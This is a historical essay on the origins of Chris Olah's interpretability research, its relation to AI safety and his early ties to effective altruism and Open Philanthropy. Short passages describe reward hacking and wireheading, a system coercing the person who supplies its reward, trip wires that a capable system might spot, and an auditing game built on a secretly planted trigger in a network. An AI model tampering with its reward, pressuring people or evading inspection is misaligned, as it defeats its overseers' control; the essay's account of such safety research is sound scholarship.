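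In its survey of related work, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a "Futurist Community" of academics and non-profits worried about the long-term effects of AI. It names the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the risks of very advanced AI. It says that these groups had not worked much on modern machine learning, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had approached the subject more philosophically. The paper itself is about practical problems that researchers could test by experiment, but it says this work should help with a wide range of risks, "both short- and long-term".

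Amodei, Olah and their co-authors avoided the futurists' methods but did not dismiss their worries. They took up some of these worries, including wireheading, in which a system tampers with the source of its own reward. They warned that if the reward comes from a person, the system may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They also suggested planting weaknesses as trip wires to catch a system that tries to cheat, and noted that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap. These passages are close to concern with catastrophe, but they take up little of the paper.

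Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog on 22 June, in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that AI would probably be overwhelmingly beneficial and that most earlier discussion of its risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative". He described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". He was evidently thinking about more capable systems and not only about faults in existing products, but he didn't say how capable those systems would be or how bad the accidents might be.

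Amodei was more open about this. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists him as a speaker at a workshop on safety and control for AI on 27 June. In his talk, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, he described fears about superintelligence as extreme versions of accident risk. He thought it was too early to work on them directly, but said the right response was a principled approach to the safety of current systems. His former boss Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei replied that people could study overpopulation on Earth, and much of what they learned might apply to Mars if anyone ever went there.

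Amodei made the point again in an August 2016 interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He said that side effects or reward hacking in a system more powerful than people could lead to the disasters that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described (Conn 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*). In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that choosing problems with both short-term and long-term versions had been an "explicit strategy".

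His example was distributional shift. Google's photo software had labelled a black person as a gorilla, partly because most of the people in its training photos were white. A long-term version of the problem might be a general AI that learned to act in a simulation and then accidentally broke things in the real world.

The cleaning robot was therefore partly a choice of framing, so its mildness is poor evidence that the authors worried only about mild accidents. Safety researchers noticed the wider purpose immediately. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called the problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. She was not a neutral reader, however, since the authors had thanked her for detailed feedback.

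However, most of the explicit statements about strategy come from Amodei. Olah probably took long-term risks seriously, since he co-authored a paper that mentions them and his own announcement is forward-looking. Neither text shows how much of his concern was about catastrophe.

### Did Olah care about safety by 2016?

Olah was clearly a major contributor to the paper. Amodei and Olah are listed first and second of its six authors, with asterisks marking equal contribution. They and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) described the paper as led by researchers at Google Brain, and Amodei called Olah "My main co-author" when he spoke to Conn.

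Olah's contribution is harder to identify, because the paper has no contribution notes like those in *Distill*. The authors acknowledge that informal writing by two of his coauthors, Steinhardt and Christiano, inspired parts of the paper, and the discussion of scalable oversight draws heavily on an essay from Christiano's blog. The remarks about speech recognition reflect Amodei's previous research. None of the five main problems has a similar connection to Olah's earlier publications.

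A conversation filmed at least seven years later suggests that much of his work was persuasion. In *Building Anthropic*, a discussion among Anthropic's founders, Amodei recalled that he had been procrastinating on another project. He and Olah decided to write down the open problems in AI safety and connect them with the machine learning of the time, because people usually discussed the subject very abstractly.

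The next speaker called the paper "almost a kind of political project". The published transcripts do not label speakers reliably, but this was evidently Olah, the only other author taking part. He said that many people did not take safety seriously at the time. The aim was to collect problems that researchers would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He remembered spending a long time talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. He no longer thought the paper's problems were the right ones, but he still valued it as a way to build consensus.

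Several details from 2016 support this account, though the founders' recollections may be flattering. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had authors from four institutions. They thanked 29 people, as well as the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish. There was also resistance. Conn watched that summer's White House symposia on AI and noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

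Olah may have had reasons other than concern about safety for getting involved. He and Amodei sat at adjacent desks, and Olah may have joined in because a friend had an interesting idea. In 2017 Amodei said only that the co-authors had all "thought a little bit about this problem" before they decided to write together, which does not suggest a strong interest. The paper also brought good publicity. Amodei told Conn that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had praised it. But he added that the reaction was more positive than he had expected, so the co-authors could not have counted on the paper helping their careers.

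Olah shared the lead on the project, signed the company's announcement and, if his memory is right, spent a long time winning over colleagues. The simplest explanation is that he cared about AI safety. Friendship may explain how he came to the project, but it doesn't easily explain what he did once he joined. Amodei told the June workshop that the group had come together in the previous few months, so Olah's concern goes back at least to early 2016. The paper gives no reason to think he was already concerned in 2014, when he was writing about the shapes of small networks.

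The acknowledgements show that the authors already had contacts among effective altruists. The authors thank Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the movement. They also thank Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, and two of its staff, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey. Open Philanthropy praised the paper in the week it appeared and disclosed that four of the authors were "friends and technical advisors".

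But the acknowledgments also include leading machine learning researchers with no such role, such as Peter Norvig, Ilya Sutskever, Ian Goodfellow and Jeff Dean. It also made sense to consult some of the safety researchers for their technical knowledge. For example, the paper cites two articles by Dewey, one of them on designing rewards for reinforcement learning. Since the six authors shared one list, a reader cannot tell who knew whom, and Karnofsky's name is not evidence that he influenced Olah.

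The funding is even less informative about Olah. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano, but the acknowledgements list no outside grant for Olah, who was at Google. Nothing in the paper suggests that Olah took part to please a safety funder, though that hope could have influenced what some of his coauthors wrote.

### Did Olah see interpretability as safety work by 2016?

None of the five problems is about understanding what happens inside a neural network. Interpretability appears near the end of the paper, under "Related Problems in Safety", in a list with privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy. The entry, "Transparency", consists of one question: "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?"

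Four citations follow, all to work on visualizing neural networks. Two are to posts by Olah, *Visualizing Representations* from January 2015 and *Inceptionism*, the DeepDream post he wrote with Mordvintsev and Tyka. The others are to a 2015 paper by Jason Yosinski and colleagues and a 2016 paper by Anh Nguyen and colleagues on generating images that strongly activate particular neurons. Amodei and colleagues don't cite Olah's earlier work anywhere else.

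The entry connects his research with safety in print, 21 months before *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The authors wrote that many topics on the list were closely related to accidents or overlapped with them, and they expected useful connections between the two. But they used "safety" very loosely. The policy entry, for example, covers the economic effects of machine learning and cites research on how many jobs automation might replace. A topic's place on the list may therefore mean little more than that it had something to do with the social impact of AI.

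"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves interpretability out of its five problems because it classifies accidents, and an opaque network is not an accident. Opacity does make accidents harder to foresee or diagnose, so interpretability belongs among the remedies.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses five approaches to preventing side effects and ten to preventing reward hacking, and none involves examining a network's neurons or weights. The word "transparency" appears twice in the main discussion, both times in reference to a system's behaviour. In one case, a robot would act so that an observer could easily infer its goal. In the other, better oversight would give the robot a reason to communicate openly.

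Scalable oversight was the most obvious place for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to mention interpretability. If the robot hides a mess under a rug, its owner might glance at the floor and approve, but an owner who could see what led the robot to its decision might notice the trick. The paper doesn't include this idea, although Olah was one of its two lead authors. Satyanarayan and Olah proposed something similar in 2018, when they suggested that people should give feedback on how a model had reached its decisions.

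Perhaps he had not thought of it yet. He may also have left it out because the paper was supposed to contain problems that sceptical colleagues would accept, and interpretability had fewer results to point to in mid-2016 than it did after the work on feature visualization. Promoting his own speciality could also have looked self-serving. These are guesses, and the documents from 2016 give no reason to prefer any of them.

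Olah also studied a different kind of system from those the paper treats as most dangerous. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says accidents are likely to become more serious as systems act more autonomously in complicated environments. It describes systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech recognisers, as having "relatively limited potential to cause harm". An image classifier like InceptionV1 falls into that group. Understanding one might still produce methods that work on riskier systems, but the paper doesn't make that argument. Olah's announcement for Google mentions neither transparency nor interpretability.

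The best evidence that the authors did connect opacity with safety is Amodei's talk at the June workshop. He said he and "pretty much" all his collaborators had become interested in safety through working with deep neural networks, which had become very powerful but could be "very opaque" and unpredictable. Amodei also warned that when many deep-learning components communicate with each other, it becomes harder for a person to understand what is happening and intervene.

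Olah sat next to Amodei and worked on this kind of opacity, so by 2016 he probably thought interpretability was relevant to safety. That doesn't mean he believed his own research was a way to make AI safe. By 2019 he could explain to Hubinger in detail how it might do so, but no document from 2016 contains a comparable explanation.

### Did safety lead Olah to interpretability?

Olah began studying the insides of neural networks before the paper came out, so it cannot explain why he started. It cites two of his works, both from 2015, and neither gives safety as a reason.

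Amodei's remark at the workshop, if it is accurate for Olah, suggests the opposite order, in which the authors first worked with neural networks, then noticed how opaque and unpredictable they were, and became interested in safety as a result. Olah's 2014 post fits this fairly well, since he complained there that it was hard to know what a network was doing. But Amodei was summarising six people's histories in one sentence, and the summary is incomplete even for him, since he told Conn that he had known for some time about the work of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about machines smarter than people.

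Olah's work after the paper is more revealing than the paper. He had just helped write a research agenda for AI safety, so he had five problems to choose from if he wanted to work on safety directly. Amodei did work on safety directly. He moved to OpenAI in July 2016, and a year later he told Wiblin that he and Christiano were the safety team, with a third person about to join.

By then the two of them, with Tom Brown and three researchers at DeepMind, had published their paper on learning from human preferences, which addressed both reward hacking and scalable oversight. Olah was not a coauthor. He stayed at Google Brain and continued working on visualization. The main 2017 article from this work does not mention safety.

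One explanation is that his fascination with neural networks mattered more to him than the agenda he had just helped write. Another is that he believed interpretability would do more for safety than any of the five problems. His later comment that they were not really the right problems fits the second explanation, but he made it after years of progress in AI and after helping to start Anthropic. A letter or blog post from 2016 or 2017 comparing interpretability with the five problems could settle the matter, but there is no such comparison in the published texts from those years.

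Circuits are different, because safety could have been one of Olah's reasons for studying them from the start. He began that work in 2018, when he had been concerned about safety for about two years, and in March of that year he and Satyanarayan published their argument about using interpretability for human oversight. The 2016 paper makes a safety motive more likely by showing that his concern came before his work on circuits. But he had also been trying to understand neural networks since at least 2014, and that interest alone could have led him to circuits.

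## When did ties to effective altruism begin?

Olah met Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, in 2012 or 2013. Olah had not yet joined Google Brain, and his work on feature visualization and circuits was years away. The date matters because, on the later-safety reading, the founders' work gained a safety purpose as they grew closer to effective altruism.

A "tie" to effective altruism can mean knowing effective altruists, advising an organization they run, taking their money, or belonging to the movement. Friends and funders leave records of the first three. Belonging depends partly on how people see themselves, so the only good evidence of it is a person's own public statement. Most of the evidence again concerns Olah.

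### The dinner with Karnofsky

Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 how he had met Karnofsky. Olah was friends with Amodei, who as a graduate student was giving what Olah called a "fiscally irresponsible" share of his stipend to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded. Amodei met Karnofsky through these donations, and the three had dinner.

Olah used the occasion to pitch his work on 3D printing. He was writing free design software, which he hoped would help bring printers to everyone and perhaps end scarcity. Karnofsky replied that the project did not seem valuable but was a great way to develop skills. Olah was annoyed, and probably took a few years to agree.

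Olah counted the conversation as a small reason for giving up 3D printing, alongside Nielsen's seminar and the loss of his main collaborator. Wiblin then asked whether Karnofsky had recommended machine learning. "No, not at all," he said. He was already excited about it for other reasons, mainly because nobody knew what was going on inside the networks.

This is a recollection from about eight years later, but it is more credible because Olah was speaking on an effective altruist podcast. Its listeners would probably have enjoyed hearing that Karnofsky had sent him into AI, and he told them the opposite.

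Karnofsky was also unlikely to recruit people to AI safety at the time. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He later explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had assumed more people with relevant expertise would say so if advanced AI were a serious danger. He had also thought that a powerful system could work as a tool for people to consult, without pursuing goals of its own.

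His views began to shift after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people working in machine learning. These people's colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks without having concrete reasons to dismiss them. The favourable reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* changed his mind further, and by early 2015 he considered the danger real.

Someone who knew Karnofsky in 2012 or 2013, then, knew a person whose main work was evaluating charities. The effective altruism movement was barely established. By Karnofsky's account, 80,000 Hours became a full-time organization in 2012, and the term "effective altruism" became prominent only in 2013.

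Olah could have learned about AI risk from Amodei instead. In October 2013, Amodei and Steinhardt discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky and Yudkowsky (MIRI 2016). Olah thanked Amodei and Steinhardt for their comments on his April 2014 blog post about small networks. He therefore knew at least two people who took the arguments about AI risk seriously enough to debate them with MIRI, and he had probably heard those arguments himself. But the post doesn't give safety as a reason for the work.

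### Conversations at Google Brain

Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had tried to have a few conversations about effective altruism at Google Brain, "and I think people were just confused by me." He gave no date, but he was describing being about 20 in a group of some 30 people, which suggests that the conversations took place during his internship, between 2014 and 2016.

The remark is better evidence of Olah's personal interest than the dinner, which he could have attended just because a friend invited him. He chose to raise the subject with colleagues who did not share his enthusiasm and were unlikely to reward him for it. He did not say that they talked about AI, and they may have discussed which charities to support.

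Their confusion could also help explain why he didn't mention safety in his early articles, but only if he was already concerned about it when he wrote them.

### Advising Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell. In early 2016 its staff were preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and Karnofsky, the executive director, wanted to know how soon very powerful systems might arrive. On 6 May, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) named Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as the technical advisers with whom he had discussed this question most. He called them close friends he had met "through GiveWell and effective altruism".

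Karnofsky did not say when they became advisers. They had already spent several months on one task, so the role goes back at least to the beginning of 2016 and perhaps to 2015. They could have given informal advice earlier. Open Philanthropy's staff first looked into AI risk in January 2014 and talked to a few AI researchers, but Karnofsky did not name them.

He introduced Olah as a Google Brain researcher who had co-written a popular paper on visualizing the "thought process" of neural networks, evidently the work behind DeepDream. Olah's research on the insides of networks was therefore one of his qualifications for the job, so the job cannot be why he began that research.

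The advisers' task was to list "core open problems", meaning important kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. They also discussed research that might solve these problems. Open Philanthropy hosted a meeting between them and three other early-career researchers, and all six continued to refine the list.

Karnofsky wanted the researchers' input for a forecast about "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He concluded that progress on a fairly small number of problems might be enough to produce it. Together, the researchers' estimates suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but he did not report their individual views.

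The 2016 safety paper leaves it unclear how capable a system Olah had in mind. This post helps to clarify that, because it shows that he was thinking seriously about AI that could transform the world by early 2016. Karnofsky described the work as time-consuming and so speculative that it was unlikely to advance anyone's career directly, so Olah probably took part because the question interested him or because he thought it important. However, he could have expected powerful AI without fearing it, and Karnofsky deliberately left the risks for a later post.

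The same month, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a highly capable system pursuing the wrong goal could cause a global catastrophe. Several technical advisers were helping Open Philanthropy identify the most important concrete technical challenges, so it could offer funding to people working on them. Karnofsky's provisional list included systems that tamper with their own rewards, robustness to changed conditions, and the "transparency" and "understandability" of machine learning.

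By May 2016, Karnofsky, who headed an organization that Olah advised, had publicly connected transparency with preventing AI accidents. Olah was an obvious person to suggest the idea, but Karnofsky did not credit anyone with it. Even if Olah did not suggest it, Karnofsky's public statement makes it more likely that Olah saw the connection too.

On 24 June, within days of Google's announcement of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Karnofsky added a link to the paper for readers who wanted to know more about the technical challenges. The paper did much of what he had asked his advisers to do, but he did not say that it came out of their work for him, and Amodei later said that he and Olah had come up with the idea themselves. The six researchers who met at Open Philanthropy may not have been the six people who wrote the paper. Karnofsky named only three of the researchers, and the list they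 made was about what AI could not yet do.

### Reviewing MIRI's research

That September, MIRI announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. In the announcement, MIRI identified Olah, Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt, four of the safety paper's six authors, as technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

The four advisers had helped Open Philanthropy decide how much to give MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI's staff submitted five recent results, mostly about how a reasoning system should assign probabilities to logical statements that would take too long to check. Two advisers and one or two outside academics reviewed each of the four written papers. The advisers then spent a day discussing the research with Karnofsky and two of his staff.

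They generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It gave MIRI a third of the $1.5 million a year that it had considered. The advisers and staff did broadly agree that MIRI deserved some support for drawing attention to the alignment problem early.

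Olah's verdict is unknown. Three of the four advisers let Open Philanthropy publish some of their reviews anonymously. The only adviser whose opinion it described individually was Christiano, who tended to be the most favourable.

By the summer of 2016, Olah was judging technical safety research for a funder with close ties to effective altruism, which is a much stronger connection than having dinner with the funder's director. But the four advisers criticized the main research programme of MIRI, which Open Philanthropy considered part of the effective altruism community, so they did not simply adopt the movement's views. All four either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches to safety based on it, so they may have been inclined to prefer work closer to their own, although Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach.

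They also influenced Karnofsky, whose forecast relied on their judgement. He admitted that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber" that reinforced his belief in the importance of AI risk. Olah was among the people whose opinions helped turn Open Philanthropy towards AI.

### Did effective altruists pay for the research?

Olah worked at Google and then OpenAI until the end of 2020. Two Open Philanthropy grants in those years, both from March 2017, were related to the founders' work, but neither was for interpretability research.

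The smaller one helped pay for the Distill Prize, which rewarded clear explanations of machine learning. According to Distill, the prize had an initial endowment of $125,000 from Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000 of this and handled the administration. The prize was legally separate from the journal Distill, which neither funded nor awarded it.

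Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* gives the reasons for the grant. Its staff hoped that a culture of fully understanding machine learning systems would make harmful side effects less likely. They also wanted to meet researchers who wrote clearly, since they might be more willing to think about the risks of advanced AI. The staff thought better explanations could eventually make systems more interpretable and so reduce those risks, but this was "not a major consideration".

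If Open Philanthropy had been trying to build up interpretability as a branch of AI safety through Olah, its staff would have had strong reason to emphasize that benefit. They also estimated only a 10% chance that the prize would fail without their money. Olah was a donor rather than a recipient.

The journal had other backers. When Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, announced its launch, they named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as collaborators.

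The larger grant went to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave it $30 million in general support over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research where he saw promising work to do. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money.

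Olah joined OpenAI in 2018, while the grant was still running. Some of the money may therefore have helped pay for the Clarity team, but nobody can trace general support to a particular group of researchers. The grant was also a small part of OpenAI's resources, as the company's founding backers had pledged $1 billion, more than 30 times as much.

Karnofsky's seat on the board may have mattered more than the grant. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of activation atlases emphasized safety, whereas Google's did not, and OpenAI by then had a director from an organization that had made AI risk a priority. This is consistent with OpenAI encouraging Olah to mention safety, though there is no sign that Karnofsky was involved in the announcement. Olah had also already written about safety while at Google.

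The grant involved unusually close personal ties. Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this but did not mention Olah, who was still at Google. It generally stopped publishing such disclosures in August 2017, so the lack of one about Olah after he moved to OpenAI is little evidence that he had no such ties.

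### Who identified with the movement?

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (September 2016) wrote that he identified as part of the effective altruism community. In a longer account accompanying the post, he put himself and most of his housemates among people who were "sympathetic to the goals of effective altruists but not tightly integrated into the community". So someone who identifies with the community may still feel only loosely attached to it.

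Amodei and Christiano were living with Karnofsky by the following March, but Karnofsky did not name the housemates he was describing. Even if he was describing them, his description would not show how they saw themselves.

Olah's remarks suggest that he sympathized with effective altruism. He tried to interest his colleagues in it, and he told 80,000 Hours that one of his youthful decisions was "altruistic, but not especially effective". He didn't say in either case that he was an effective altruist. Karnofsky's statement that they met through the movement doesn't establish that he was one either, since Karnofsky was describing how their friendship began.

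What Anthropic's founders say about effective altruism in 2025 or 2026 is relevant to this period only if they are recalling it. People who reject the label now may have accepted it in 2014, and the founders of a large company have commercial and political reasons to care how close they appear to any movement. The working relationship with Karnofsky has lasted. He is now on Anthropic's staff and works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, but his current job doesn't show what Olah believed before 2018.

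### What the order of events implies

| Date | Ties to effective altruism | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 or 2013 | Olah has dinner with Karnofsky and Amodei | He is working on 3D printing |
| About 2013 | Amodei and Steinhardt discuss MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky (October) | Olah switches to machine learning |
| 2014 to 2015 | Olah probably tries to discuss effective altruism at Google Brain | First blog posts; DeepDream |
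| 2016 | Olah is advising Open Philanthropy by the start of the year and later helps to review MIRI's work | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives money to the Distill Prize and OpenAI | "Feature Visualization" |
| 2018 | Karnofsky is on OpenAI's board | Olah moves to OpenAI and starts on circuits |

When Olah began studying circuits, he had known Karnofsky for about five years and had been an adviser for at least two. These dates rule out the simplest version of the later-safety reading, in which effective altruists arrived after the founders had begun this research and gave it a new purpose.

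Olah met effective altruists early, but perhaps they influenced him only later, when they turned their attention to AI. Karnofsky did not accept the case for AI risk until about 2015 and made it a priority only in 2016. The first clear evidence of Olah's own concern is the June 2016 safety paper.

The timing is consistent with influence from effective altruism, but also with other explanations. Thousands of people signed the 2015 open letter on AI research, so interest in safety was growing well beyond effective altruism, and Amodei had been talking to MIRI since at least 2013. Olah worked on visualization both before and after he became an adviser, so effective altruism did not give him his research subject, whatever its effect on his views about safety.

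The early ties to effective altruism weaken one possible argument for the safety-first reading, that the 2016 paper proves machine learning researchers came to worry about safety independently of the movement. When it was published, both lead authors had known Karnofsky for at least three years, four of the six authors advised his organization, and he was looking for a list of technical problems like theirs. Olah's concern may have been early and sincere, but nobody can show that it was independent of effective altruism.

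Nobody can show that effective altruism caused Olah's interest in AI safety. Olah wanted to help people before he met Karnofsky. He had left university to support an acquaintance whom the police wrongly suspected of making bombs, and he then hoped to end scarcity with 3D printers. His wish to help people could have drawn him to both effective altruism and AI safety.

Olah's friendship with Amodei could also explain much of the pattern. Amodei was discussing AI risk by 2013, connected Olah with Karnofsky, and later led the safety paper with Olah. Olah might have come to care about safety through that friendship even if he had never met anyone else in the movement.

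## What have the founders said about their own motives?

Hubinger's November 2019 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, is the fullest early account of how Olah connected his research with safety. In a comment on the post, Olah called it "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

Hubinger wrote that Olah thought a lot about the safety of artificial general intelligence, but that nobody had really recorded those thoughts before. One of them had already appeared in the 2018 passage on human feedback, but the rest were new to the public. So Olah had a developed view of how his work might make AI safe before he published his first article on circuits. However, he endorsed the post only as a description of his "present" views in late 2019.

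### Four routes from interpretability to safety

Hubinger listed four ways interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance.

Olah compared auditing a system before release to a mulligan, a golfer's free second attempt after a bad shot. If developers found that the system had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they could throw it away and train another. This might not work on a system that was trying to fool the inspection tools.

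Olah's team at OpenAI was already working on auditing. They didn't want to rely on luck to find faults, so they measured their progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher received only the altered network and had to work out what had changed using interpretability tools, without looking at examples of its mistakes. Olah hoped that people who could do this reliably could also catch real alignment problems.

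Researchers mostly improved networks by trial and error, keeping whatever raised their scores on standard tests. Olah expected that understanding why a network worked would let them improve it on purpose and foresee how it might fail. He also expected it to change attitudes, and compared networks to bridges. People who have only seen builders pile up wood to make a bridge may not realise that a bigger bridge is anything to worry about. Once they have watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done so.

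Feedback on reasoning was the proposal from 2018, which Olah now compared to teachers asking students to show their work. His team was also developing "model diffing", a way to compare two networks and describe their differences in terms of concepts people understand. Hubinger suggested that an overseer could use model diffing to follow how a network changed during training.

**Microscopes instead of agents.** Olah thought that safety researchers had too readily accepted that people would build agents, meaning systems that act in the world. Developers could instead train a network only to make predictions, examine what it had learned, and decide themselves what to do. His example was Google Translate, which gives people translations, whereas a "microscope AI" would let them see everything the network had learned about language. Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes,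 so he mostly bet on the other three routes.

All this depends on people being able to understand very capable networks. Olah believed they could, and saw this belief as one of the biggest differences between him and others in AI safety. He imagined translating a network into readable computer code, even if the result was as long as the core of the Linux operating system. His optimism came from finding InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier, perhaps because weak networks lack the capacity to form clear concepts. He expected networks to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would become increasingly alien.

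Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post on the forum, thought the first three routes were good reasons to work on interpretability, but he doubted that people could understand powerful systems this way and did not expect inspecting neurons and weights by hand to scale. A sceptic might suspect that Olah started from research he enjoyed and then looked for a reason why it mattered. Olah's safety case rested on optimism he had gained from his research, so at least part of it must have come after the research began, but that would be true whether the case was sincere or a rationalization.

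Olah's concern that his own success might do harm is harder to explain away. Understanding networks could help people build more powerful ones sooner, which he accepted would be a drawback. He argued that if designs based on understanding beat those produced by automated search, AI would advance faster, but researchers would also know more about what they were building. If those designs did not beat automated search, interpretability would not speed up AI in this way and would still be useful for auditing. He added in a comment that the automated methods were well ahead, so he expected interpretability to be useful before it sped up AI. He said he would be more cautious about this argument if interpretability already seemed to be speeding up AI.

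By 2019, Olah was evidently concerned about very capable future systems as well as everyday reliability. He worried about understanding neural networks too soon, which makes most sense if faster progress could be dangerous. Someone who was merely curious about the networks would have little reason to worry about this.

Hubinger's post is weaker evidence about why Olah did the research. Hubinger began by asking how interpretability could help with AGI safety, so he reported what Olah thought it was useful for. Olah could have believed it would help with safety without having taken it up for that reason.

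### New explanations for older projects

Hubinger presented two of Olah's earlier projects as part of this thinking about safer AI. Olah had described both differently on other occasions.

One was the microscope idea, which Hubinger illustrated with a passage from *Visualizing Representations*, Olah's January 2015 blog post. In the post, Olah compared networks to telescopes that make data visible, but he did not contrast this use with building agents or suggest that it would be safer.

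Either the idea gained a safety purpose between 2015 and 2019, or Olah left that purpose out of the blog post. His 2019 comment makes the first somewhat more likely. He wrote that Carter and Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea of microscope AI and that Cammarata had coined the term, so the idea was at least partly developed with others and was not a plan he had kept to himself since 2015.

The other project was the journal *Distill*, which Hubinger says Olah founded to help change machine learning as a discipline. Researchers built their careers on conference papers that set new records on standard tests. A respectable journal for visualizations and explanations would instead give them credit for understanding networks, which would support deliberate design and the use of networks as microscopes.

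When Olah discussed *Distill* with 80,000 Hours in 2021, he said he had been frustrated that writing excellent explanations did not help people get jobs or promotions. He wanted to encourage people to write more of them and to make interactive visualizations. He did not mention safety. Both he and Hubinger described the journal as an adapter between unusual work and the academic system, but they gave different reasons for wanting one.

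Olah's version is probably closer to his original motive, because it is his own account and he gave it to an audience that would have welcomed a safety reason. Hubinger may still have been right about what Olah hoped for in 2019, since people who come to care about safety can sincerely see a new purpose in work they started for other reasons.

### What Olah said in 2021

Olah said much more about his motives in two interviews with Wiblin. In the one about his life, he recalled becoming obsessed with the fact that neural networks could do things nobody knew how to program, and that no one knew what was going on inside them. "That question just really hooked me," he said, adding that it became a big motivator. He said that "19-year-old Christopher" had really wanted to know, and that this hadn't really changed.

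Olah remembered DeepDream in much the same way. Mordvintsev gave a talk on his first results, and Olah was so excited that he dropped all his other projects to work on them. Olah did not mention any danger from AI in either story.

These memories are good evidence that curiosity was an early motive, because they match his writing from 2014 and 2015 and he shared them with an audience that cared about AI risk.

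Safety came up mainly when Olah discussed his current work. In the more technical episode, he told 80,000 Hours that he worried about "unknown unknowns". Developers can test for the problems they expect, but a more capable system may suddenly behave in a way nobody thought to test. He had recently seen an example in CLIP, the OpenAI system with multimodal neurons. He and his colleagues had found neurons for almost every characteristic that American anti-discrimination law protects, including pregnancy. People checking such a system for bias would probably think of race and gender but might not think to check for discrimination against parents.

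Olah called this concern "a big part of my motivation for wanting to study these systems", but in the same sentence he rephrased it as a view about how studying them could make things safer, which describes a benefit rather than a motive. He was speaking off the cuff and may not have meant to distinguish the two, so the quotation alone cannot show how much safety motivated him.

Wiblin asked Olah whether interpretability had ever helped to make a system work better. Olah knew of cases where it had revealed problems, but of none where it had led to a fix. He said that in some ways he liked the fact that his research generally hadn't made models more capable and had been "quite purely safety oriented". He was contrasting safety with capability, and so describing what the work had achieved, although out of context the remark sounds like a statement of why he had done it.

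Olah also explained the scientific style of the circuits research. A colleague he respected had once told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". Olah thought the case for interpretability as an approach to safety depended crucially on whether people could understand neural networks at all, so he tried to produce results that were objectively correct, even if they covered only small parts of a network. The largest circuit he and his colleagues had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

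If he remembered correctly, *Zoom In* could have served a safety purpose without mentioning safety, by convincing sceptical scientists that such understanding was possible. He spoke only about a year after the article came out, so he had less time to forget his reasons than he did for events in 2013. By the time he spoke, however, he had also helped found a company focused on safety.

He said the hope of a future in which people understood their world was "part of what motivates me", a motive distinct from both safety and simple curiosity. He could imagine a future in which AI was safe but people had become irrelevant, living happily in a world they did not understand, and he found that sad.

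That feeling goes back at least to his January 2015 blog post, in which he feared that people would be shut out of understanding. The post drew on remarks by Hamming and Victor about unthinkable thoughts. In 2021 he used those remarks again in an argument about safety, when he answered a listener who doubted that anyone could understand a superintelligent system.

Olah advised other researchers to look for work that most people undervalue. Some can find it because they care about something others neglect, such as safety or animal welfare, and others because they have an insight their colleagues lack. He said the second reason described a lot of his own work, because he believed, unlike most people, that enough effort would make neural networks understandable.

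Although safety was one of his own examples, he explained his work another way. This is slight evidence that safety wasn't his main reason for choosing interpretability. But his insight explains only why he expected to succeed, and he may have wanted to succeed because of safety.

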